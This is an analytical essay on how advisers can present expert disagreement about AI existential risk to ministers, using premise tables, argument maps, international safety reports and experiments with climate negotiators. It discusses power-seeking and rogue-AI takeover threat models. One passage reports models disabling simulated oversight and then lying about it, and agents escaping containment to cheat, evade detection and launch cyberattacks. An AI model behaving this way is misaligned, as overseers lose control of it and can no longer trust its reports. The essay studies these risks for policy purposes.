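A tool like this suits the dispute between Cunningham and the median economist about growth. Each could enter their beliefs about automation and bottlenecks, then replace them one at a time with the other's to see which change closed most of the gap. With an optional setting, the simulated investors are unsure how much computing power automation requires and revise their beliefs as results arrive, much as Janssen and de Vries's simulated decision makers did.

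GATE would be less helpful in a dispute over catastrophe. It simulates output, investment, automation and other economic quantities, and by default a benevolent planner chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Another optional setting covers benefits of AI research that investors ignore, which lead them to invest too little. An expert worried about catastrophe would also want a setting for dangers that investors ignore, which lead them to invest too much. Epoch AI lists further simplifications, including that GATE sets no limits on training data and adds no new work tasks as AI takes over existing ones.

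The three perspectives from cultural theory wouldn't transfer well to AI either. In the climate runs, the individualists expected the fastest technical progress and worried least. In the AI debate, people who expect fast progress are often among the most worried, and some sceptics doubt the risk because they expect slow progress. Modellers would do better to base the worldviews on the experts' own answers.

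A model of AI risk could reasonably start with the four long-run assumptions that Rosenberg and colleagues identified, which range from the timing of AI progress to society's response. Each camp's answers would be guesses, because there is no historical record to test them against. The camps would also have to agree on how the four answers combine, or run two versions of the equations. But the model could be small, since two camps' answers to four questions give 16 combinations, and testing two policies would take 32 runs for each version. An adviser could then show a minister which of the four answers, when changed on its own, reverses the choice of policy.

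## Tables, maps and charts that keep expert views apart

An adviser can also use a structured display to set the camps' assumptions side by side without running a model. The display is a table, map, chart or interactive model that keeps each view separate and shows its premises. How useful it is depends mostly on what the adviser asks the experts before making it.

### One row for each expert

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published the answers of 16 American climate scientists as charts with a separate row for each person. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program, reproduces two of them. On each row, a line covers every value the scientist thought possible, a box marks the middle half of the probability, and a dot marks the best estimate. Readers can see how uncertain each scientist was from the length of the line, and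 how much the scientists disagreed from how far apart the boxes are.

One chart shows the scientists' estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. All but one of them broadly agreed. The other chart shows their estimates of the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, which varied much more even though the two quantities are closely related. Climate sensitivity was already a much-discussed number, so some of the agreement may have come from everyone knowing the usual answer. An adviser on AI could check for this by asking experts about a less familiar quantity as well as the probability of extinction.

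Readers can also use rows of individual estimates to check a consensus statement. CCSP shows 24 experts' estimates of how strongly airborne particles affect the climate, next to the 2007 range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Thirteen experts' ranges started clearly below the panel's and seven ended above it, so the panel may have been overconfident.

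Analysts choose experts to cover the main schools of thought, so the number of rows on each side of a table mostly reflects whom they invited. Readers may still count the rows as votes, despite Keith's warning about treating shares of experts as probabilities. A table with one row for LeCun and one for Yampolskiy is also misleading, because it makes each man seem to represent half the profession. Where a survey shows how many experts share a view, the adviser should print that number beside the row.

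Rows also show the spread of views without the reasons for it. When Morgan and colleagues asked forest ecologists how a warmer climate would change the amount of plant matter in forests, the experts sometimes disagreed about whether it would rise or fall, and the chart doesn't show why. *Uncertainty, assumptions, and value commitments in the knowledge-base of complex environmental problems* (van der Sluijs, 2006) describes one remedy, Andy Stirling's proposal to use ranges whose two ends reflect opposing assumptions. The AI panel's medians for catastrophe by 2100 would then appear as "2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid". The labels belong on the chart itself because, as van der Sluijs warns, people who borrow a number from another field tend to drop its caveats.

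*Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* questions whether subjective probabilities can capture everything an expert knows, which is a more basic objection to the boxes. An expert who refuses to give a probability needs a row too, even if it holds only a sentence.

### Premise by premise

A premise table breaks each expert's conclusion into steps. The best-known one on AI risk started with *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which contains the six premises that Bates used. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

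Each probability comes with reasons, including reasons why the premise might be false, so a sceptic can see what to dispute. For example, Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, if the earlier premises hold. He explains the other 35% by noting that smaller accidents may prompt people to act, the systems may have limited abilities, and companies have strong incentives to avoid disasters on this scale.

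Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, then asked reviewers for their own probabilities. The table gives four of their sets of answers with Carlsmith's.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Ben Garfinkel | David Wallace | Anonymous engineer | Carlsmith | Daniel Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 30% | 10% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
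| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 15% | 30% | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 95% | 10% | 65% | 90% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 30% | 75% | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 75% | no answer | 70% | 95% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 65% |

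Wallace and the anonymous engineer, who both put the risk at 2%, are a real example of the false agreement between experts A and B. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070 but thinks they would almost certainly do great damage in the circumstances described. The engineer expects them to be possible but thinks people would probably prevent damage on that scale. A breakthrough in AI capabilities should therefore alarm Wallace much more than the engineer.

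An adviser can also use the table to work out how much each premise contributes to the gap between two experts. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, a little over 100 times Garfinkel's 0.4%. Kokotajlo's answer is five times Garfinkel's on the difficulty of building safe versions, 3.2 times on disempowerment and 2.6 times on whether the systems become possible. The other three premises together contribute another factor of 2.6. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total. The difficulty of building safe versions has the largest share, about a third.

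The table's figures are less exact than they look. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked only for rough probabilities on loosely defined claims. One anonymous reviewer's answer could have meant either more than 99% or more than 0.99%. Garfinkel was surprised that his own answers implied only 0.4% and would have guessed a couple of percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Each column needs a date because some figures, such as the 5% for Carlsmith, no longer reflect the expert's view.

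Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is also well above the 44% produced by multiplying the six answers. One possible reason is that the table leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges this and treats the product as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI.

Some reviewers objected to the list of premises itself. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that figure is much too low. He answered three broader questions instead of six, giving 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought a table should list what has to go right for people to survive, and Eli Lifland made a similar complaint. Teshi called these two framings "default-success" and "default-failure", and choosing the form's premises meant choosing between them before anyone entered a number.

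Carlsmith tried to correct for framing by restating the argument with three premises, and again in terms of avoiding disaster. His estimates stayed close to 5%, but he had deliberately kept them consistent and admits that the exercise does little to remove the bias. A better check would be to have each camp write its own list of premises and the other camp assign probabilities to them.

Different lists of claims are hard to compare, however. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches Carlsmith's premises to the claims whose evidence it reviews, but notes that the two sets are closely related, not identical. An adviser who copied evidence from one list to the other would have to check the wording of every item.

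### Argument maps

An argument map can show one belief affecting several others, whereas a premise table works only if the argument runs in a single line. Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew the disputed claims as boxes and joined them with arrows to scenarios and research approaches. One box covers whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly on the way to human-level AI. A sudden jump would leave little time to correct mistakes, so readers who expect one have more reason to want something close to proof that a system is safe, while those who expect gradual progress can put more trust in trial and error.

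The map helps a minister see why two experts recommend different research. But it doesn't show who believes what, or how strongly, so a claim held by one researcher can look as important as one held by hundreds. It also omits premises that its authors considered uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, though outsiders may well dispute them. A reader pointed out that the map leaves out deliberate misuse of AI and whether developers will be careful by default.

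Even a map's authors can forget why they drew part of it. A few months after drawing one arrow, an author told a reader who asked about it that he couldn't be certain of the original reason. He also declined to add another arrow because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Every map has limited space, so whoever draws it decides which of the experts' arguments to include.

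*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extends Cottier and Shah's diagram, using a literature review and discussions with experts. Its software can also take probability estimates. The team planned to let users enter their own probabilities or those of chosen experts, and the software would then calculate how likely each outcome was. Running the diagram separately for each camp would preserve the disagreement, but the plan also allowed a weighted average of experts' probabilities, which would hide it.

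The map became too large for a single page. Most boxes in its top-level diagram open into further diagrams, and the team needed a series of articles to explain them. An arrow between two boxes means that learning about one should change the probability of the other, not that one causes the other. The software sometimes draws a two-headed arrow where the influence runs only one way. Editing the full model also required an expensive licence. Few ministers would read past the first diagram, so the full map is more useful to an adviser, who can find the boxes on which two camps disagree and show the minister only those.

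### Letting readers set the inputs

Interactive models, such as GATE for economic growth, calculate a result from inputs the reader chooses. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, offers one for AI timelines. That model's inputs include how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer software tasks and how long those tasks must get before AI can replace human programmers.

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that AI can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours. Reader A thinks AI will replace programmers once it can do tasks of about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings away, and expects a doubling every four months. Reader B thinks the threshold is about 130,000 hours, or 13 doublings, and expects a doubling every seven months. A therefore expects programmers to be replaced in 28 months, and B in 91. If A adopts B's rate of progress, A's estimate rises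 to 49 months. If A adopts B's threshold instead, it rises to 52. The two assumptions matter about equally, and A and B can quickly work this out without resolving their disagreement.

The reader can change only the inputs that the modellers provide. Someone who thinks task length is the wrong measure of progress cannot enter that view. Many people will also keep the default settings, so officials may quote the modellers' own opinion as the answer. Publishing several complete sets of inputs, each approved by an expert whose view it represents, would make the default less influential. A timeline model also does not estimate whether the systems will be dangerous when they arrive, which was the bigger dispute in the 2023 collaboration.

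### Putting a name to a dissent

Intelligence agencies have an older and simpler method, which is to name the dissenter. In the October 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the estimate printed its dissent under the bureau's name.

The dissent included reasons. The majority relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which it thought were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The State Department's bureau accepted the view of Department of Energy specialists that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not revived its nuclear weapons programme.

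The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed, on other grounds, that the programme had restarted. Counting the agencies for and against that conclusion would have hidden the department's doubts about the most important premise.

The State Department's bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but the layout weakened this warning by placing it about 60 pages away from the passage it concerned. The version released to the public that month mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but didn't name their agencies. Named dissent also shows readers only the disagreements that a participant is willing to raise. The bureau, for example, joined the other agencies in wrongly judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

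A body like the AI Security Institute could easily use the same method. Any staff who reject the sentence that Burnham read to MPs could add a signed paragraph directly beneath it, naming the premise they doubt.

### Extracting premises with language models

Collecting experts' reasons by interview is slow, and experts have already published many of them. Koçak and colleagues built a system in which two language models separately break a speaker's argument into premises and a third produces the final version. The models then compare an optimist's argument with a pessimist's to find claims that can't both be true. A disagreement counts as a root if it doesn't depend on any of the others.

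For LeCun and Yampolskiy, the system found seven disagreements and three roots:

- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones
- whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance

The remaining four disputes, including one over whether developers can make AI reliably obedient, all depend on whether progress will be gradual. An adviser could turn the three underlying questions into rows of a table in an afternoon.

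Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the system had extracted from summaries of 30 speakers' views. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. An earlier version had done worse on the same summaries, so some of the improvement may come from tuning the system to familiar material. The students also worked from summaries written by language models, not from the interviews, and they did not check the system's search for disagreements, which is the part an adviser needs most. Until someone tests that search, the adviser should send each expert the list and ask what is wrong with it.

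The system doesn't show how much each root matters either. Podcast guests rarely give a probability for each of their premises, so an adviser would still have to ask for those probabilities.

### A display for two camps

The table below adds reasons and possible observations to a premise table. Its probabilities are illustrative, but they multiply to about 20% for the concerned camp and 0.12% for the sceptical camp, which were the camps' final medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. The figures in the top two rows are also close to forecasts the camps made. Most of the reasons come from LeCun, Yampolskiy, Carlsmith and the project's participants. The observations are suggestions that the camps would need to confirm.

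| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Concerned camp | Sceptical camp | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work | 90%. Progress has been fast. Lower if it stalls for a decade. | 90%. Same reason and same test. | 0% |
| People use these systems widely and give them real power | 95%. Competition punishes anyone who holds back. Lower if companies and armies keep people in charge for years at a clear cost. | 80%. Society may choose not to use the most powerful systems. Higher if banks and armies let AI act without approval. | 3% |
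| Some systems seek power that nobody meant them to have | 60%. Training selects for behaviour that developers can measure, not for the goals behind it. Lower if researchers learn to read a system's goals reliably. | 20%. People design AI and have no reason to give it a drive to dominate. Higher if power-seeking persists after developers train against it. | 21% |
| People fail to stop them | 50%. A system that can rewrite itself may allow no second try. Lower if defenders repeatedly contain systems as capable as their own. | 2%. Failures will start small, and other AI systems will help contain them. Higher if a rogue system survives for months despite serious efforts to shut it down. | 62% |
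| The result is an existential catastrophe | 80%. Such systems would have little reason to let people recover. Lower if escaped systems settle for limited power. | 40%. People live in many remote places and are hard to eliminate. Higher if weapons able to kill everyone become easy to make. | 13% |
| Overall | About 20% | 0.12% | |

The row on stopping rogue systems accounts for 62% of the gap on a log scale (log 25 ÷ log 178). The concerned camp's figure in that row is 25 times the sceptics', and the total difference is a factor of about 178. With these numbers, a minister who wanted to narrow the disagreement would fund tests of containment before more tests of capability, because the camps already agree about capability.

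In percentage points, the effect of agreeing on that row again depends on whose figure both camps adopt. They would still be nearly 18 points apart if they both used the concerned camp's 50%, but less than one point apart if they both used the sceptics' 2%. Good evidence that people can contain rogue systems would therefore bring the camps much closer together than good evidence that they can't.

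The 62% also depends on how the author divides the argument. An analyst could split the row into failing to notice a rogue system and failing to shut it down. If the camps differ fivefold on each, the overall estimates stay the same, but each new row accounts for 31% of the gap, so no single row explains most of it. The adviser should try at least one other way of dividing the argument before telling a minister which premise matters most.

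A table that gives each camp an equal column could mislead readers, because it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. Averaging within a camp can also produce a column that no member agrees with. Before giving the table to a minister, an adviser should put the number of people and the date at the top of each column, and ask one named member of each camp to correct their camp's column and add any missing row.

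## How international scientific reports write down disagreement

Ministers are more likely to read about a disagreement among experts in the prose of an official report than in a premise table. Two international bodies now publish such reports on AI. The older series, the *International AI Safety Report*, began when governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a shared assessment of the science. A United Nations panel published its first findings in July 2026. People often compare both with the much older climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

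### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series and has final responsibility for it. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and just over 30 of them wrote it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

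The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to accept. The writers made no specific policy recommendations, which Bengio describes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* as a condition of the original request.

The contributors include people on opposing sides of many disputes about AI risk. Narayanan, Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers, and Hinton co-wrote a paper that the 2026 edition cites for the view that human extinction is plausible. Kapoor was one of the writers. The informal reviewers included Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Garfinkel, whose answers to Carlsmith's premises implied a risk of 0.4%. But according to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government, so readers can't tell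 which contributors would defend a given sentence.

### The rules on dissent

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the series. Writers should state clearly where experts agree and "acknowledge where and why there is disagreement". If members of the advisory panel can't agree on the content, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The government wrote these procedures for the two versions of the first report. They still appear in its *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice that officials updated in July 2025 during work on the second report.

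A signed footnote could work much like the State Department bureau's dissent in the 2002 estimate on Iraq, but the rules let only panel members add one, and governments and international organisations nominate those members. Narayanan and Hinton can't add one as senior advisers. The United States had a panel member in 2024 but isn't among the countries listed in 2026, so its officials may have lost this option too. Writers are also asked to explain where and why experts disagree, but not how many hold each view.

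### How the wording changed between editions

The interim report of May 2024 was fairly open about disagreement. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio, Fox and colleagues (2024) wrote on behalf of 75 experts that "we continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and they included a one-page section headed "Differing views". They explained that opinions about the larger risks often depend on what people expect society to do to limit them, how well those steps will work, and how fast AI capabilities will advance. An adviser could ask any expert about these three points.

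The first full report followed in January 2025, under agreed principles and procedures (UK government, 2025). It described three groups of experts: those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who thought it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition describes two: those who consider loss of control implausible, and those who consider it likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe. Someone who puts the probability at 60% and someone who puts it at 2% could both belong to the second group, although they would probably disagree about any expensive safety measure.

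Two shorter updates came out in late 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer keep up with the field. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. Frequent updates also matter for recording disagreement, because experts may change their minds or find new things to argue about between editions.

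The February 2026 edition lists gaps in the evidence in its sections on individual risks, and adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its contents page no longer lists a section on differing views. In the conclusion, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate, but they find "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. These include that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated and that risk management is improving but insufficient. Two experts could accept both findings even if one put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the other at 20%.

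### Three contested passages

The table shows what a reader of the 2026 edition can learn about three disagreements.

| | Loss of control | Labour markets | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who disagrees? | "Some" experts and "others", with works cited in the notes | "Some" economists and "others", with works cited in the notes | Mostly unnamed experts, but one forecast compares two groups |
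| How many are on each side? | No figures | No figures | No figures |
| Which assumption divides them? | Future capabilities, AI behaviour and deployment, in no order of importance | Whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear | Limits on computing power, data and investment, and whether AI will speed up AI research |
| What evidence would decide it? | A list of gaps, but no deciding result | Things to monitor, but not which result favours which side | Things to monitor, and one conditional forecast |

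The passage on loss of control sets out the assumptions behind the disagreement most clearly. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. This would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Sceptics argue that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A minister could ask an expert about each of these points, but wouldn't know which of them accounts for most of the disagreement.

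The notes are a poor guide to who the two groups are. The writers cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible, one of them with Bengio as first author. They cite four for the opposing view, none of them by LeCun. One is a survey of scepticism about AI risk co-written by Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. Another is a philosophical analysis of popular arguments against existential risk, co-written by Carina Prunkl, one of the 2026 edition's two lead writers. A reader who looks up the "others" will therefore partly find people describing sceptics.

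The same passage turns disagreement into uncertainty. It begins with experts who disagree about how likely loss of control is, and ends by calling it a risk with "uncertain likelihood". A minister who read only the ending might think experts share one vague estimate. The passage cites both Field's survey and the 2023 AI Impacts survey as evidence that experts disagree, but gives no numbers from either, though these would have corrected that impression. One version of the AI Impacts question asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%.

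In laboratory tests the writers describe, models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done, but couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. The writers concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. These events bear on the sceptics' claim that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. But a sceptic could reply that people did catch the behaviour, and the February text doesn't record what the sceptics would have accepted as a failure of monitoring.

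Bengio and colleagues describe the dispute over labour markets in conditional terms. Some economists expect limited effects on total employment, while others argue that wages and employment will fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite three works for the second view, two of them co-written by Korinek. They also cite one of these, Korinek and Suh's paper on scenarios, for the milder view that effects will be muted if AI stays narrow and spreads slowly. The two sides might therefore agree if they expected the same kind of AI.

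The writers trace many of the economists' disagreements to whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. Karger and colleagues' survey, most of which came too late for this edition, gives a reason to doubt that explanation, because its economists disagreed mostly about AI's effects. But that result is about near-term growth, so it doesn't refute a claim about long-run employment.

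The labour section also has better evidence than the section on loss of control. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment, but other studies found falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Policymakers can monitor adoption, wages and employment by occupation, as the section suggests. However, steady total employment wouldn't refute the pessimists, because they predict large losses only once AI can do nearly everything. A minister needs to know which figures would differ under the two views even before AI reaches that point.

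The writers use four OECD scenarios for 2030 to show how fast AI might progress. If progress stalls, AI does tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant. If progress continues at its recent rate, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Each scenario has a possible cause and a historical comparison, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960.

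These scenarios help a reader see what people disagree about, and no expert has to defend one in public. But the writers call all four plausible and give no probabilities, so a hurried official may treat them as equally likely. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study thought the fastest of that study's three scenarios was much less likely than the other two.

The most useful forecast in the section concerns AI research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. A minister can learn from this which groups disagree, by how much, and what to watch for. The forecast would be more useful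 if the writers had specified whose estimates rose to 18%. If they were the superforecasters', that assumption brings them almost level with the experts' original figure.

The section also links a disagreement about how fast AI will be adopted to policy decisions. Some experts expect businesses to adopt AI quickly once they see gains, and others expect organisations and regulators to take years. The writers point out that policies designed for rapid adoption may be premature, while policies that assume slow adoption may be insufficient.

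### What "some experts" leaves out

A minister who reads "some experts" learns that a view exists and that the writers considered it serious enough to print, but not how many experts hold it. The sentence "some experts think this likely, while others think it implausible" would be true whether the first group made up 5% of the profession or 95%. In the main AI Impacts question, about one respondent in twenty answered 70% or more. "Some experts" could mean those few people or everyone who answered above 10%.

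Readers also can't tell from the phrase whether the same people appear in different passages. An expert who expects slow progress may be among the "others" on loss of control and among the "some" on jobs. If so, one assumption about the speed of AI progress drives several disputes, and a minister should look into that assumption first.

A fuller version needn't be much longer. The writers could have put it roughly like this:

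> In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, but answers varied widely. Experts with low estimates often expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, while those with high estimates often expect AI systems to learn to evade that monitoring. Repeated success at containing highly capable systems would support the low estimates, and a system that kept running for months despite serious efforts to stop it would support the high ones.

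The writers would have had to ask experts on both sides whether they accepted the last sentence and add a caveat about the survey's wording and respondents.

### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The IPCC uses a more systematic vocabulary. Under guidance from 2010, its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

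Separate ratings for evidence and agreement would be useful for AI because they would distinguish questions that few people have studied from questions that many have studied without agreeing. A government might pay for basic research on the first kind and a carefully designed joint test on the second. For example, an AI report could rate the evidence on AI's effect on overall employment to date as medium, with fairly high agreement, and the evidence on employment under far more capable AI as limited, with low agreement.

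The single confidence level loses some of this information. "Medium confidence" can mean that a few studies agree or that many studies conflict, and the short summary that ministers read often gives only the combined rating. Neither scale identifies the premise behind a disagreement. A minister would have learned from the ratings that experts disagree about loss of control, but not that they disagree partly about monitoring.

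Governments also have much more control over the IPCC's summaries than over the *International AI Safety Report*. Delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists and have to reach consensus, while the authors make sure it stays consistent with the full report. Governments accept the long chapters without line-by-line editing. In 2014 they removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from the summary on ways to limit climate change, though the charts stayed in the full report. The dispute was more about how the figures could be used politically than about their accuracy.

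Critics worry that a search for consensus also hides extreme outcomes. In *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in *Science*, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than another statement of what scientists agreed on. Their main example was sea level. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future rapid acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because the models couldn't represent it well, so coastal planners could not treat 59 centimetres as the worst case.

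The authors did warn in the summary that larger rises couldn't be ruled out, so they hadn't concealed the problem. Defenders of the procedure also argue that agreed text carries authority, because a government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the findings in a later negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, draws a related lesson for AI from climate change, where experience suggests that a shared, science-based picture is an important first step towards collective action. But a number is easier to repeat than its caveat, and a range that omits a poorly understood danger will probably mislead somebody.

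The IPCC handled this better in its 2021 report. For very high emissions, the report gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres couldn't be excluded because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. Governments approved both statements, so a consensus report can include the tail of a distribution. AI reports could do the same by giving the range that covers most experts' views, then describing the more extreme views separately, with their reasons.

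The comparison also suggests that government approval isn't the main cause of vague language about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* still relied heavily on "some" and "others", even though no government approves it line by line. A large team may write just as vaguely because it needs wording that all its members can accept.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Their terms last until February 2029, and they will publish a report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

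The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first output, describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, without prescribing policy. Members serve in their personal capacities. A disclaimer states that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't identify which members, if any, reject which points.

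The executive summary mentions no question on which experts disagree. It warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It leaves out the experts who consider loss of control implausible, though the *International AI Safety Report* had at least mentioned them five months earlier. The contents page lists a section on evidence gaps but none on differing views. A preliminary report has to be short, but omitting these disagreements is a weak start for a body whose mandate includes recording them.

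A minister shouldn't count the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Besides Bengio, at least four of the UN panel's members have worked on the *International AI Safety Report*: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Keith's warning about experts who learned from the same teacher applies here.

Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissenting opinions and an Advisory Council that could amend the text by a two-thirds majority. The council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by two thirds if necessary. Unlike the IPCC's procedure, this would stop one objector from blocking a sentence. But a vote can also remove an inconvenient minority view, so the notes of dissent would matter more than the voting rule.

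Publishing dissents could also help the panel address doubts about its independence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, not to influence the panel's procedures or content. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel hasn't explained how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. If readers can't see what members argued about, they can't judge whether evidence or outside pressure settled the argument. Members could answer part of the criticism by printing signed dissents next to the findings they dispute in the panel's first comprehensive report, due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

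## Experiments on how decision makers use conflicting advice

Signed dissents help a minister only if people can use conflicting advice. Researchers have tested this with climate negotiators, managers, insurers and students, usually by showing them such advice and recording what they then believed or chose. The experiments covered climate, business, insurance and gambling, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

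### Three charts for climate negotiators

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 217 policymakers at the Paris climate summit of December 2015. About half were negotiators, eight of whom led their country's delegation. In individual interviews, the policymakers first gave probabilities for four bands of warming by 2100 (below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C), assuming that countries kept their pledges. The interviewers then showed them what 30 climate models projected for one emissions path and asked for the four probabilities again.

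Every policymaker saw a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean. A randomly chosen third saw only that. Another third also saw a dot for each model whose projection fell outside the box, and the rest also saw a dot for every model.

Most policymakers moved towards the models, but not far. About 19% adopted the projections almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% didn't change any of their four answers. Bosetti and colleagues found that the average distance between the policymakers' probabilities and those implied by the models fell only from 0.41 to 0.32, about a fifth. Negotiators ended up further from the models than the other policymakers did, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their country's official position.

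Showing a dot for every model made policymakers more likely to move closer to the models in any given band. The estimated effect was 0.16, or 0.19 after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. The table gives no unit, but these figures look like differences in probability, which would mean 16 to 19 percentage points. Showing dots for only the outlying models made no difference. An adviser who wants to show how AI experts disagree should therefore be wary of a chart with a range and two famous outliers, such as LeCun and Yampolskiy, and try one with a mark for each expert.

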